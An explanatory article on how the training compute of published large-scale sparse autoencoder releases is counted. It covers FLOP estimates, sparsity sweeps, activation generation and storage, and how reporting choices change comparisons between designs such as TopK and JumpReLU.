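# Compute accounting in published large-scale sparse autoencoder releases

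## Sparse autoencoders and the costs of producing them

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to break that activity into parts a person can interpret. Since 2024, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and others have trained SAEs on models as large as GPT-4, and some of these SAEs have tens of millions of parts. The accompanying papers describe the finished SAEs in detail but disclose much less about the computation used to produce them.

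The compute needed to train sparse autoencoders (SAEs) limits who can do the research. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) wrote in *Gemma Scope* that ambitious work outside industry was rare because of the high cost of training a comprehensive set of SAEs, and they released their own set to help address this. When developers don't disclose the compute they used, it is also hard for outsiders to judge a claim that one SAE design needs less compute than another.

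### How an SAE works

A language model reads text as tokens, each a word or part of a word. For every token, each layer of the model produces a vector, typically a few thousand numbers long, called its activations. The individual numbers seldom mean anything to a person. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) works from two hypotheses about why. The first is that the model represents concepts as directions in the space of activations. The second is that it represents more concepts than the space has dimensions by using directions that are almost perpendicular. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to recover those directions from the activations of the language model under study, called the subject model.

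The SAE has an encoder and a decoder. The encoder multiplies the activation vector x by a matrix, adds a bias and applies an activation function σ. The result, f, is a list of M non-negative numbers, where M is far larger than the length of x. Each of the M units is a latent (many papers say "feature"), and M is the width of the SAE. The decoder holds one fixed direction per latent and adds these directions up, each weighted by the value of its latent, to rebuild the original vector:

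$$f = \sigma(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{dec}\,f + b_{dec}$$

Training adjusts the matrices and biases to reduce the reconstruction loss, ‖x − x̂‖², which is the squared distance between the vector and its reconstruction. With so many latents available, an SAE trained only on this loss could reconstruct x almost perfectly by activating thousands of them at once, but the result would be no easier to interpret than the original vector. The design therefore needs a sparsity constraint, which keeps all but a few latents at zero on any given token. Sparsity is usually measured by L0, the average number of latents active on a token. In the Claude 3 Sonnet SAEs that Templeton and colleagues trained, which had up to 34 million latents, L0 was below 300 and the reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. One latent responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in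 both text and images.

Wide SAEs also tend to accumulate dead latents, which have stopped activating. Researchers commonly count a latent as dead if it doesn't activate over 10 million tokens. About 2% of latents were dead in Anthropic's 1-million-latent SAE, and about 65% in its 34-million-latent SAE. Dead latents still use computation during training, so designers have added mechanisms to prevent them, which have their own settings.

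### Three ways of enforcing sparsity

The older SAEs use the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which turns negative values into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. A ReLU alone does not make active latents rare, so the training loss needs a penalty. Researchers penalise the L1 norm, which is the sum of the latents' values, multiplied by a coefficient λ. They do not penalise the number of active latents (L0) directly, because a tiny change to a weight almost never changes a count and so gives the training algorithm no gradient to follow. The L1 norm falls when latents become inactive, but it also falls when active latents shrink, so these SAEs understate how strongly a concept is present. The main setting left to choose is λ, and experimenters learn what L0 a value gives only by training with it. A good value also depends on how the activations are scaled, so Anthropic's λ of 5 is meaningful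 only with Anthropic's scaling method.

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, removed the sparsity penalty. Their TopK function keeps the k largest latents on each token and sets the rest to zero, so L0 equals k by construction and the loss contains only the reconstruction error. Researchers still have to choose k, but they don't have to search for the coefficient that produces it. To keep latents alive, the OpenAI team added an auxiliary loss that trains a few hundred dead latents to model what the main reconstruction missed. This adds about 10% more computation and two more settings, the number of dead latents and the weight of the extra loss, though training was not very sensitive to either. A drawback of TopK is that every token gets exactly k latents, however simple or complicated it is.

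*Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum et al., 2024) presents JumpReLU, which addresses a defect of the plain ReLU. A latent's input may be high when its concept is present and low, but sometimes still positive, when the concept is absent. A ReLU passes these small positive values, so the latent is active when it should not be. Training can push them below zero by lowering the bias, but this also reduces the latent's activation when the concept is present. JumpReLU instead gives each latent its own threshold, setting inputs below it to zero and leaving those above it unchanged.

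Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind penalised L0 directly, estimating the missing gradient from inputs in a narrow window around the threshold. The window's width, the bandwidth ε, is a new setting. Too narrow a window makes the estimates noisy, and too wide a window biases them. The team swept ε and settled on 0.001, which Gemma Scope and Gemma Scope 2 also use. JumpReLU therefore requires choosing both λ and ε, though anyone who scales activations the same way can reuse this value of ε. In the original version, λ again controls L0 only indirectly. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a penalty that grows with the squared distance between the number of active latents and a target, so the experimenter can aim for a particular L0 from the start.

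Every design also needs a width, a learning rate, a batch size and a number of training tokens. The designs differ in how much searching it takes to reach a target sparsity. *SAEBench* (2025), a benchmark for comparing SAEs, targeted six L0 values from 20 to 640 for each combination of layer, width and SAE type. It warned that the types trained with a penalty might miss those targets, while the TopK variants allowed L0 to be set directly.

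### The large releases

On 21 May 2024, Anthropic published its work on Claude 3 Sonnet, then its mid-sized production model. It had trained three ReLU SAEs, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents, on the model's middle layer, but did not disclose the model's size. OpenAI followed in June with a TopK SAE of 16 million latents, trained on GPT-4 activations for 40 billion tokens. The same paper also evaluates SAEs with 128,000 and 1 million latents. OpenAI released weights only for SAEs trained on GPT-2 small, a far smaller open model, but outsiders can inspect the 16-million-latent SAE through a viewer.

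Both projects took a single layer of a closed model. The later suites cover whole open models. Gemma Scope, from August 2024, consists of JumpReLU SAEs on every layer and sublayer of Google's Gemma 2 2B and 9B and on three layers of the 27B model, with widths from about 16,000 to 1 million. In October 2024 He, Shu and colleagues (2024), in *Llama Scope*, presented 256 SAEs on Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. They trained two widths, 32,000 and 128,000, at four positions in each of the 32 layers, using TopK and converting the results to JumpReLU afterwards. (A quarter of the 256 are transcoders, a close relative that predicts the output of a sublayer from its input.)

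Google DeepMind announced the successor suite in *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) on 19 December 2025. The suite covers five Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, with widths from about 16,000 to 1 million, and includes sparse models that span several layers at once. *Qwen-Scope* (Qwen Team, 2026), released in May 2026, provides TopK SAEs for all layers of seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models, with widths from 32,000 to 128,000 and k set to 50 or 100.

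### What development compute consists of

Development compute is all the compute a team uses to reach a release. No standard breakdown exists for SAEs, but two groups have worked one out for larger models. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) covers Olmo 3, a family of open language models. It separates the final training runs from development (hyperparameter searches, failed runs and data experiments) and from the generation of synthetic training data. Excluding data generation, development took 82.2% of 8.34 million GPU-hours, so a figure for the final runs alone would cover less than a fifth of the total. *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* (López-Rauhut, Landrieu and colleagues, 2026) analyzes the training logs of Moshi, a speech model from the French laboratory Kyutai. The final models accounted for less than 4% of the compute, and debugging and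 failed runs for almost 14%.

Those percentages are not a reliable guide to SAEs, though the categories are more applicable. Olmo 3 went through at least six rounds of development, one for each stage of its training, while most SAEs have a single stage. The same group had put the development share at only about half for an earlier project that centred on pretraining.

A final run produces an SAE that the team releases or reports as a main result. A sparsity sweep is a set of runs that differ only in the sparsity setting, and each run gives one point on the curve of reconstruction against L0. A tuning run helps the team choose a setting such as the learning rate, and the team doesn't need its SAE afterward. An abandoned configuration is a design that the team trained, judged worse and dropped. For example, McDougall and colleagues tried building multi-layer models by simply joining single-layer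 ones, found latents that duplicated each other, and developed another method.

Failed runs are those lost to a bug, a hardware fault, or divergence, where the loss grows instead of falling. They can be hard to distinguish from tuning runs, because a run that diverges during a learning-rate search still helps identify a rate that is too high. López-Rauhut and colleagues count a run as failed only if nobody used it to choose settings, and the same rule works for SAEs.

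The remaining compute is used outside the SAE's own training. Activation generation means running the subject model over billions of tokens of text to obtain the vectors that the SAE trains on. If a team stores these vectors and reuses them for many runs, there is no single correct way to divide the compute for generating them among the SAEs. Inherited compute is the compute used to train an earlier SAE that serves as a starting point. Google DeepMind started its SAEs for the instruction-tuned (chat) Gemma 3 models from finished SAEs for the pretrained versions, and it built its multi-layer models from single-layer ones. A total for the whole suite counts these earlier runs once, but an estimate for one multi-layer model omits them unless someone adds them.

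### One project, three totals

Suppose a team wants SAEs for one layer of one model, and let one unit be the compute used by a full-length training run. The figures here are invented.

| Work | Cost in units |
|---|---|
| Generating and storing the activations | 6 |
| Tuning the learning rate: eight runs of a quarter length | 2 |
| An abandoned activation function: three full runs | 3 |
| Two runs that crashed halfway | 1 |
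| A sparsity sweep: five full runs, all released | 5 |
| Total | 17 |

The team can truthfully report that its SAE took 1 unit of compute to train, that the release took 5, or that the project took 17. A newcomer reproducing one of the SAEs from the published settings would instead need 7 units, which covers one training run plus the activations. A second team that adapts one of the five SAEs to a related model with a fifth of a run can truthfully report 0.2 units.

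Most of the difference between 1 and 17 comes from work that produced nothing for users, but the difference between 1 and 5 comes from counting five SAEs that anyone can download. Gemma Scope follows the same pattern on a larger scale. Lieberum and colleagues count more than 400 SAEs in their main release, but over 2,000 when they include the versions at different sparsity levels, or roughly five for each combination of location and width. A researcher who wants to study layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B may need only one of them, and can treat the others as a search for the right sparsity that somebody else has already run. The versions at different sparsity levels are the main result for researchers comparing SAE designs, because they compare curves and each curve needs several points.

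Work from 2025 makes the sweep look more like tuning. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) argue that L0 has a correct value. In their experiments, SAEs mixed correlated concepts in single latents when L0 was too low and also mixed concepts when it was too high, and most commonly used SAEs had an L0 that was too low. If a correct value does exist, most runs in a sweep use the wrong L0 and are much like runs that test learning rates. The sweep may also be partly avoidable. *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets to Preserve Interpretability* (2025) describes an SAE trained once for all sparsity levels up to 128 active latents, which reconstructed activations at least as well as separate TopK SAEs trained at 32, 64 and 128. It seems best to report the sweep's compute separately, so that readers can include or exclude it.

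Readers can ask which of these parts a published figure includes, such as Google DeepMind's statement that Gemma Scope used over 20% of the training compute of GPT-3, and whether the answer changes which architecture appears to need less compute. SAE designers already base their claims on different parts. Rajamanoharan and colleagues focus on the compute per run, calling JumpReLU more efficient to train than TopK because a training step needs no partial sort to find the k largest values. Gao and colleagues recommend TopK partly because it simplifies tuning, which affects the number of runs.

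Both can be right. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a run takes 1 unit of compute with a penalty-based design and 1.2 with TopK. A team that wants one SAE with an L0 of 50 might need three penalty-based runs to find the right λ, and would use 3 units instead of the 1.2 needed with TopK. A team that wants five points along the curve, and doesn't much mind where they fall, can use every run, so it would need 5 units with the penalty-based design and 6 with TopK.

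## Counting the compute of a single training run

The invented project above measured compute in full training runs. For a real SAE, anyone can estimate the compute of one full run from the length d of the activation vectors, the width M, and the number of training tokens T.

### The dense estimate

Almost all the arithmetic in an SAE is matrix multiplication. The encoder and decoder matrices each have d × M weights. Multiplying a vector by a matrix takes 2 FLOP per weight, one multiplication and one addition. A forward pass on one token therefore takes 2dM FLOP for the encoder and 2dM for the decoder.

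Training also needs a backward pass, which works out how to change each weight so that the loss falls. This takes two further products of the same size for each matrix. One finds the gradient, meaning how the loss would respond to a small change in each weight, and the other passes the error back to whatever fed the matrix. The total is 6 FLOP per weight per token:

$$C \approx 6 \times 2dM \times T = 12\,dMT$$

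*Efficient Dictionary Learning with Switch Sparse Autoencoders* (Mudide, Engels and colleagues, 2024) uses the same formula for a single training step, with the batch size in place of T. The formula gives a dense estimate because it counts the compute for every latent on every token, including the great majority that are zero. It leaves out the activation function and the optimizer's weight update, which take little compute compared with the matrix products at ordinary batch sizes.

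The estimate also slightly overcounts. The last of the six products passes the error back through the encoder to the activations. Because training an SAE doesn't change the subject model, this product is needed only to adjust a bias that many SAEs subtract from their input, and another method does that with much less compute. An implementation that uses this method performs about 10dMT operations.

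Training compute is proportional to both width and tokens, so it rises quickly when both increase. Gemma Scope's widest SAEs have 64 times as many latents as its narrowest and were trained on four times as many tokens, so training one on the same activations takes 256 times the compute.

### A check against Gemma Scope

Lieberum and colleagues give one timing that allows a check. After optimizing the training step, they could process a batch for an SAE of width 131,072 in 45 milliseconds on eight of Google's TPUv3 chips. They put the model FLOP utilization (MFU) at about 50.8%. MFU is the arithmetic that training requires, according to a formula, divided by the most the chips could do in the same time. Google Cloud's *TPU v3* lists a peak of 123 teraflops per chip, or 1.23 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. Eight chips could perform at most 4.43 × 10¹³ FLOP in 45 milliseconds, and 50.8% of that is 2.25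 × 10¹³.

For the other side of the comparison, the batch size was 4,096 tokens, but Lieberum and colleagues don't name the Gemma model behind the timing. Gemma 2 9B is the likely one, since it is the only model for which they trained this width at every layer. Its activations have 3,584 dimensions, and the formula gives

$$12 \times 3{,}584 \times 131{,}072 \times 4{,}096 \approx 2.31 \times 10^{13}\ \text{FLOP per step},$$

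about 3% more than the timing implies. The smaller Gemma 2 2B, with 2,304 dimensions, would give 1.48 × 10¹³, which is a third too low.

The check is partly circular, because Lieberum and colleagues needed their own formula to calculate 50.8%. The agreement suggests that they also counted about 6 FLOP per weight per token, but it can't confirm that the chips performed that many operations. The 45 milliseconds alone gives only an upper limit of 4.43 × 10¹³ FLOP.

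Extending the timing to a full run of 8 billion tokens gives about 1.95 million steps and an estimated 4.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. At 45 milliseconds per step, without interruption, the run would last about 24 hours and use 195 chip-hours.

### What sparsity changes

A TopK SAE with 65,536 latents may have only 128 active on a token. The decoder then needs to add up only 128 directions, and multiplying the other 65,408 by zero is wasted work. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI wrote kernels (low-level GPU routines) that skip most of this work. The table lists the six products, with k for the number of active latents and B for the batch size. The sparse column is estimated from their description.

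| Product | Dense FLOP per token | With sparse kernels |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder, forward pass | 2dM | 2dM |
| Decoder, forward pass | 2dM | 2dk |
| Gradient for the decoder weights | 2dM | 2dk |
| Gradient for the latents | 2dM | 2dk |
| Gradient for the encoder weights | 2dM | 2dk |
| Gradient for the input bias | 2dM | 2dM/B |
| Total | 12dM | about 2dM + 8dk |

The encoder's forward pass stays dense because finding the k largest latents requires computing all of them. The input-bias gradient takes little compute because the kernels sum the errors over the whole batch and then multiply by the encoder matrix once, instead of once per token. With 128 active latents out of 65,536, the 8dk term adds less than 1%, so the total is close to a sixth of the dense estimate. Gao and colleagues accordingly put the theoretical saving at up to 6 times.

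The saving in time can be smaller or larger than 6 times. Sparse operations collect scattered rows from memory, which GPUs do less efficiently than large dense products, and Gao and colleagues found only that the encoder's forward pass was "much of the compute". They also report that a naive implementation could be an order of magnitude slower than theirs at the largest scales, but their version also divided the work among GPUs better.

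The auxiliary loss that revives dead latents reuses the encoder's forward pass, so it adds only about 10% to training compute. Gao and colleagues don't say what SAE width this figure applies to. In FLOP, reconstructing with 512 extra latents would add about 6% for an SAE with 32,768 latents and almost nothing for one with 16 million. The 10% figure is therefore probably a high estimate for the largest runs.

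The choice between the two counts can also change how large an architecture's advantage appears. Mudide and colleagues proposed the Switch SAE, which divides the latents among N small "expert" SAEs and uses a router to send each token to just one of them. They say it needs up to 128 times fewer FLOP per activation than a TopK SAE of equal width. At that extreme, 128 experts share 24,576 latents, so each has only 192, and the router's compute is no longer negligible beside that of the single expert that runs. Including the router in their formula reduces the factor to 96. If both designs also use sparse kernels, with 64 active latents, it falls to about 30. Both figures are estimates made here from the published settings. The Switch SAE still uses far less compute per token on any of these counts, though it reconstructs somewhat worse at equal width.

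### OpenAI's 16-million-latent run

OpenAI hasn't published the length of GPT-4's activation vectors, so an outside estimate for its largest SAE can only be a multiple of d. With M = 16 million and T = 40 billion, the possibilities are:

| Assumption | Estimated compute |
|---|---|
| All six products dense | 7.7 × 10¹⁸ × d FLOP |
| Only the encoder's forward pass, plus 10% for the auxiliary loss | 1.4 × 10¹⁸ × d FLOP |
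| Only the encoder's forward pass | 1.3 × 10¹⁸ × d FLOP |

The answer probably lies near the lower end, because Gao and colleagues wrote that their largest SAEs would not have been feasible without these software improvements. If d were 10,000, to take an illustrative value, the run would have used between 1.3 × 10²² and 7.7 × 10²² FLOP. Even with the real value of d, the two ways of counting would still differ by a factor of six. The estimate covers only the training that took place, and the team stopped the run before the SAE had converged because they lacked the compute to continue.

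### FLOP, accelerator-hours and money

The FLOP count of a training run depends on the method and its settings, so a reader can recalculate it from a paper years later. Accelerator-hours, the number of chips multiplied by the hours they ran, also depend on how efficiently the software used the hardware, so a run at 25% utilization takes twice as many hours as the same run at 50%. If a team measures elapsed time, the hours also include time the chips spent waiting for data, saving checkpoints or restarting after a crash. Monetary cost covers all of this plus expenses that don't involve accelerators, such as disks and paid services, but it changes with prices and discounts.

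Recent reports on training language models show that utilization over a whole run can be lower than the quoted figure. In the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), utilization was 21% during steady pretraining and 18% when the average included warming up after restarts. *Reversible Foundations* (2026) distinguishes two speeds for the same reason. It recommends the speed of the training step for judging software, and the speed over the whole run, including checkpoints and data loading, for budgeting machine time. Gemma Scope's 50.8% utilization describes only a single optimized step, so the 195 chip-hours estimated from it are a minimum.

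Data loading is a bigger problem for SAEs than for language models. A language model reads one integer per token, whereas an SAE reads a vector of several thousand numbers and does little computation on it. In the Gemma Scope example, a batch of 32-bit activations takes up 59 megabytes, and the chips need a new one every 45 milliseconds, or 1.3 gigabytes per second. This is consistent with Lieberum and colleagues' statement that one SAE on Gemma 2 9B needs more than 1 GiB/s from disk. If the disks were half as fast as required, the chips would be idle about half the time, which would double the accelerator-hours without changing the FLOP count. For the narrowest Gemma Scope SAEs, even moving the data from the host computer to the chips could take longer than the training step.

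These differences are large enough to reverse a ranking. HierarchicalTopK, the method for training one SAE at many sparsity levels, does more arithmetic than ordinary TopK because it calculates a reconstruction error at each level. Yet in the timings in *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets to Preserve Interpretability*, a step took 10.05 milliseconds with HierarchicalTopK and 10.48 with OpenAI's TopK kernel. The reason was better code. When the team gave TopK the same improvement, which combines the error calculation with the decoder, it took 9.92 milliseconds and was ahead again. The team also found that it could calculate the error at every eighth level without losing quality. That reduces the theoretical FLOP of the loss eightfold, but the loss is such a small part of the step that the time hardly changes. (They made these timings with batches of 64, against roughly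 8,000 in their actual training, so the absolute values say little about a full run.)

The gap between FLOP and GPU time can be wider for small networks. *Lattice Deduction Transformers* (2026), a paper on puzzle-solving models, not SAEs, describes a model that trains with 78 to 114 times fewer FLOP than two rivals. Its advantage in GPU time is smaller because the small model leaves much of the GPU unused. Two of the other models in that comparison need the same FLOP per step, but the released code for one runs about seven times as fast as the implementation tested for the other.

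Some papers count only training tokens, which is a risky substitute for any of the three units. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (Vafaii, Rao and colleagues, 2026) presents BeFOND, which has no encoder and instead finds the active latents for each token by repeated refinement. With 524,000 latents, BeFOND matched Gemma Scope SAEs on sparse probing, a test of how well individual latents detect known concepts. It did so after about 6 million training tokens, compared with 8 billion for the Gemma Scope SAEs. BeFOND uses more compute per token, but it would have to use over about 1,300 times as much to cancel the advantage. However, 8 billion is where Google DeepMind stopped training, and its SAEs may have reached the same probing score much earlier.

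A figure labelled "FLOP" may actually measure GPU time. *Matryoshka Language Model Suites* (2026) calculates training FLOP by multiplying GPU-hours by the GPU's peak speed, and notes that this mixes the model's arithmetic with hardware utilization. That method would give 4.43 × 10¹³ FLOP for the Gemma Scope step instead of 2.31 × 10¹³. It is reasonable for comparing two runs on the same machine, which is how the paper uses it, but the results can't be compared directly with estimates from 12dMT.

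Lieberum and colleagues had to choose between storing activations and regenerating them for each run. Disk space has no equivalent in FLOP, so they compared prices and found that storage was typically at least ten times cheaper.

### Published figures for single SAEs

Few papers report the accelerator-hours used to train a single SAE, and most that do describe academic projects on small models. Jing, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Teach the Way It Thinks*, trained two SAEs on models with under 2 billion parameters, to choose training data for mathematical reasoning. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) gives times for two groups of SAEs, but the times are approximate because other users shared the GPUs. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives a single figure for its language-model SAEs.

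| Source | Run | Accelerator-hours per SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Jing and colleagues | Qwen3-1.7B, 80 GB of text | 116 (four A100s for 29 hours) |
| Jing and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, same text | 352 (eight A100s for 44 hours) |
| *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* | 1.5 billion tokens | about 12 (H100) |
| *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* | 300 million tokens | about 3 (H100) |
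| *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* | One language-model SAE | about 24 (A100, 40 GB) |
| Estimate from Lieberum and colleagues | Gemma 2 9B, width 131,072, 8 billion tokens | about 195 (TPUv3) |

The hours in different rows can't be compared directly, since an H100 is faster than an A100 and both are faster than a TPUv3. In an extreme case, the main SAE in *SPARC* (2025), which covers SAEs for vision models, trained in under 25 minutes on an H100, while a comparable earlier method took about three days on an RTX 6000. The earlier method used more than 170 times as many GPU-hours, but the datasets differed as well as the chips. The 25 minutes also exclude running the vision models to obtain the activations.

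The two runs by Jing and colleagues should be much easier to compare, because both used the same type of GPU, the same text, and a width M of 64d. Compute per token is therefore proportional to d². Qwen3-1.7B has activations of length 2,048 and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B of length 1,536, so for equal numbers of tokens the second SAE should have needed 56% of the compute of the first. But it took three times as many GPU-hours, which is more than five times as many per estimated FLOP. Slow data loading, poor scaling from four GPUs to eight, or more passes over the text could each explain this. Jing and colleagues report neither utilization nor token counts for these runs, so a reader can't identify the cause or confidently convert the hours into FLOP.

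In Jing and colleagues' paper, counting the SAE's training run also changes which data-selection method uses the least compute. Choosing data with the Qwen2.5-Math SAE took 32.6 GPU-hours, against 61.7 and 277.4 for two rival methods that don't need an SAE. They excluded the SAE's training from this comparison as a one-time expense of compute and reported it separately, on the grounds that others can now use the public SAEs in Qwen-Scope. Those SAEs cover Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models, but not Qwen2.5-Math. With the 352 GPU-hours of training included, the SAE method uses the most compute of the three for a single selection. Its cumulative total would fall below that of the 277.4-hour method on the second selection of this size and below that of the 61.7-hour method on the thirteenth.

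## Generating and storing the activations

The 12dMT estimate excludes the compute used to run the subject model and generate the activation vectors. For a single SAE on a large model, this can be far more than the compute used to train the SAE.

### The forward pass

The subject model's weights don't change while an SAE trains, so generating activations requires a forward pass but no backward pass. The forward pass takes about 2 FLOP per parameter per token, or 1.6 × 10¹⁰ FLOP per token for a model with 8 billion parameters. Attention adds a little more, depending on the length of the text. A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only some of its weights, so the estimate includes only those weights.

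The forward pass can stop at the layer the SAE is trained on, so an SAE halfway through the model needs only about half the compute of a full pass. Anthropic trained its SAEs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, and He et al. list OpenAI's as trained on a layer about five-sixths of the way through GPT-4. Neither company has published its model's parameter count, so outsiders can't estimate the FLOP used to generate the activations.

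A published compute total may or may not include generating the activations, depending on the unit and on how the team organized the work. A FLOP total calculated from 12dMT excludes generation. A GPU-hour total includes it if the subject model and the SAE ran in the same job, but not if an earlier job had already saved the activations to disk. Two teams could therefore train identical SAEs on identical hardware and accurately report very different GPU-hours.

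### Saving the activations once

Google DeepMind saved the activations for Gemma Scope before training on them. Lieberum and colleagues stored them in 32-bit precision, which took about 100 TiB for 8 billion tokens at a single site (one position in one layer) of Gemma 2 9B. All sites of the 2B and 9B models came to about 17 PiB. With the 27B model, the longer runs and some spare tokens, the total was about 20 PiB. (Gemma Scope 2 later took about 110 petabytes.)

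Reading so much data is itself a problem, since every SAE in a sparsity sweep needs the same vectors. The team therefore had several training jobs share data servers. Each server reads its slice of a site's data from disk into a buffer, and the jobs request batches from that buffer, so one disk read can supply the whole sweep. Jobs run at different speeds because of crashes, interruptions and differences in SAE width. Each job tracks the batches it has processed, and a server can go through the data again for a job that has fallen behind. As a result, the SAEs in a sweep don't all see the same data in the same order, but the team considered the gain in efficiency well worth it.

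Lieberum and colleagues' claim that storage is ten times cheaper than regeneration compares keeping the activations for 10 to 100 days with regenerating them once. They add that the exact figures depend on the model and the infrastructure, and a rough estimate suggests that the infrastructure matters a great deal. Regenerating 8 billion tokens with Gemma 2 9B takes about 1.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or some 670 TPUv3 chip-hours at 50% utilization. At illustrative prices of $2 per chip-hour and $20 per terabyte of storage per month, regeneration costs about $1,300, while storing the activations from one site costs about $700 for 10 days and $7,300 for 100 days. For storage to be ten times cheaper at 100 days, it would have to cost less than 40 cents per terabyte per month. That price may be realistic for a company that runs its own data centers, but a team renting disks can't count on it.

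Saving activations makes more sense the more often a team would otherwise have to regenerate them. Lieberum and colleagues wanted to sweep sparsity separately from other settings and to "retrain SAEs at will". They say generating activations during training would be better if disk space or speed were limited, or if a team knew in advance exactly which combinations of settings it wanted.

Generating Gemma Scope's activations took an estimated 9.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP, about 1.5% of the compute Google DeepMind reported using for the release (a fifth of GPT-3's training compute). This assumes one full pass per model, over 16 billion tokens each for the 2B and 9B models and 8 billion each for the 27B and instruction-tuned 9B models. The percentage is low because the team trained so many SAEs on the same activations. If it had trained only one SAE for each combination of site and width, generation would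 have added an estimated 8% to the SAE training compute. A FLOP total doesn't include the 20 PiB of disk space.

For much larger models, one pass is a substantial job even when the activations come from a single layer. *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes collecting activations for 3 billion tokens from Kimi K2 Thinking, a mixture-of-experts model with a trillion parameters. Goodfire's engineers modified a program for serving models to users and reached 14,000 tokens per second on each eight-GPU machine. Ten machines took six hours, or about 480 GPU-hours, and the compressed activations filled about 33 TB. Goodfire estimates that a simpler implementation would have taken closer to a week on the same hardware, which would have used more than 20 times as many GPU-hours for about the same number of FLOPs.

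### Generating activations during training

The Llama Scope team didn't save its activations because, the paper explains, it lacked the infrastructure to store and read vectors of about 8 kilobytes per token. Llama Scope estimates that saving them would require roughly 2 TB of disk space and a throughput of 500 MB per second. At 8 kilobytes per token, 2 TB holds activations for only about 250 million tokens, which is modest by Gemma Scope's standards.

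They used a producer-consumer arrangement instead. Each GPU holds a full copy of Llama-3.1-8B, a share of the SAE's weights and a buffer of activations. The language model fills the buffer, and the SAE then trains on vectors drawn from it in random order. When the SAE has used half of the vectors, training pauses while the buffer is refilled and reshuffled. Shuffling is necessary because neighboring tokens in a document have similar activations. With this method, they could train an SAE on an 8B model using a single A100 GPU.

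A drawback is that SAE training has to wait for the subject model to produce activations. Supplying 500 MB of activations per second means processing about 61,000 tokens per second. Full passes of an 8B model at that rate would take roughly 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, about three times the peak speed of an A100. *Train Sparse Autoencoders*, the guide to the current software from OpenMOSS, the group behind Llama Scope, warns that generating activations takes up most of the training time.

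The other drawback is that if the team trains two widths at the same position, it has to generate the same activations twice. He et al. put this redundant generation at "1-2 times" what saving the activations would need.

### How many SAEs share a pass

The table compares one full pass of an 8B model with training SAEs of the two widths in Llama Scope. All figures are per-token estimates for activation vectors of length 4,096. The sparse column is for training with kernels like those of Gao and colleagues.

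| SAE width | SAE training, dense | SAE training, sparse kernels | Full pass of the subject model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 1.6 × 10⁹ FLOP | 2.7 × 10⁸ FLOP | 1.6 × 10¹⁰ FLOP |
| 128,000 | 6.4 × 10⁹ FLOP | 1.1 × 10⁹ FLOP | 1.6 × 10¹⁰ FLOP |

Generating the activations for one 32,000-latent SAE therefore takes 10 times as much compute as training it, or 60 times as much if training uses sparse kernels. For the wider SAE, the multiples are 2.5 and 15. A paper that reports only the SAE's training compute could omit more than 90% of the compute a newcomer would need to reproduce a single narrow SAE.

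The proportions change completely for a whole suite, because one pass produces activations at every layer. Consider 256 SAEs arranged as in Llama Scope, with two widths at each of 128 positions. By the dense formula, training them all takes about 1.03 × 10¹² FLOP per token. If all of them train on the same number of tokens, generation adds the following:

| How the team shares full passes | Generation, relative to SAE training |
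|---|---|
| One pass for the whole suite | 1.6% |
| One pass per position, shared by both widths | 2 times |
| One pass per SAE | 4 times |

Stopping each pass at the last layer needed would roughly halve the last two figures. Llama Scope's comment about repeated generation suggests that it was close to the last row, unless SAEs at several positions were trained from the same pass, which the paper doesn't discuss. Its "1-2 times" seems to compare the two methods at one position. The redundancy could be far greater when compared with a single pass for all 128 positions.

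Multiple SAEs can share activations even when these are generated during training. *Sparsify transformers with SAEs and transcoders*, a software library from the nonprofit research group EleutherAI, never saves activations, but it can train SAEs for many layers at once from the same forward pass. Users can't manually set a different learning rate or width for each layer, so this sharing helps to build a suite of SAEs but not to compare settings.

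### Smaller caches

Two papers from November 2026 found ways to store activations in much less disk space. In *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data*, Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2026) studied how many different activations an SAE needs if it can train on the same ones repeatedly. They trained SAEs on Llama-3.1-8B for a fixed total number of tokens and varied how many were unique. Reconstruction improved quickly as the number of unique activations grew, then leveled off. An SAE with 32,000 latents trained for 1.28 billion tokens came within 0.005 of the best explained variance using 40 million unique activations, each seen 32 times. One with 128,000 latents needed 160 million.

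Reuse reduces compute as well as storage, but by less, because the SAE still trains on every repetition. Koriagin and colleagues give a formula for the ratio of total compute without reuse to total compute with it:

$$\frac{N\,(C_{gen} + C_{SAE})}{U\,C_{gen} + N\,C_{SAE}}$$

N is the number of training tokens, U is the number of unique activations, and the two C terms are the compute per token for generation and for SAE training. With the dense figures above and full passes, the 32,000-latent SAE needs 32 times less storage but only about 8 times less compute. The 128,000-latent SAE needs 8 times less storage and 2.7 times less compute. The compute figures are estimates because the team didn't measure running times. The experiments also used far fewer tokens than the 4 to 16 billion used for Gemma Scope. If reuse becomes common, papers will need to report the number of unique tokens too,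 because readers will no longer be able to infer the compute for generation from the number of training tokens.

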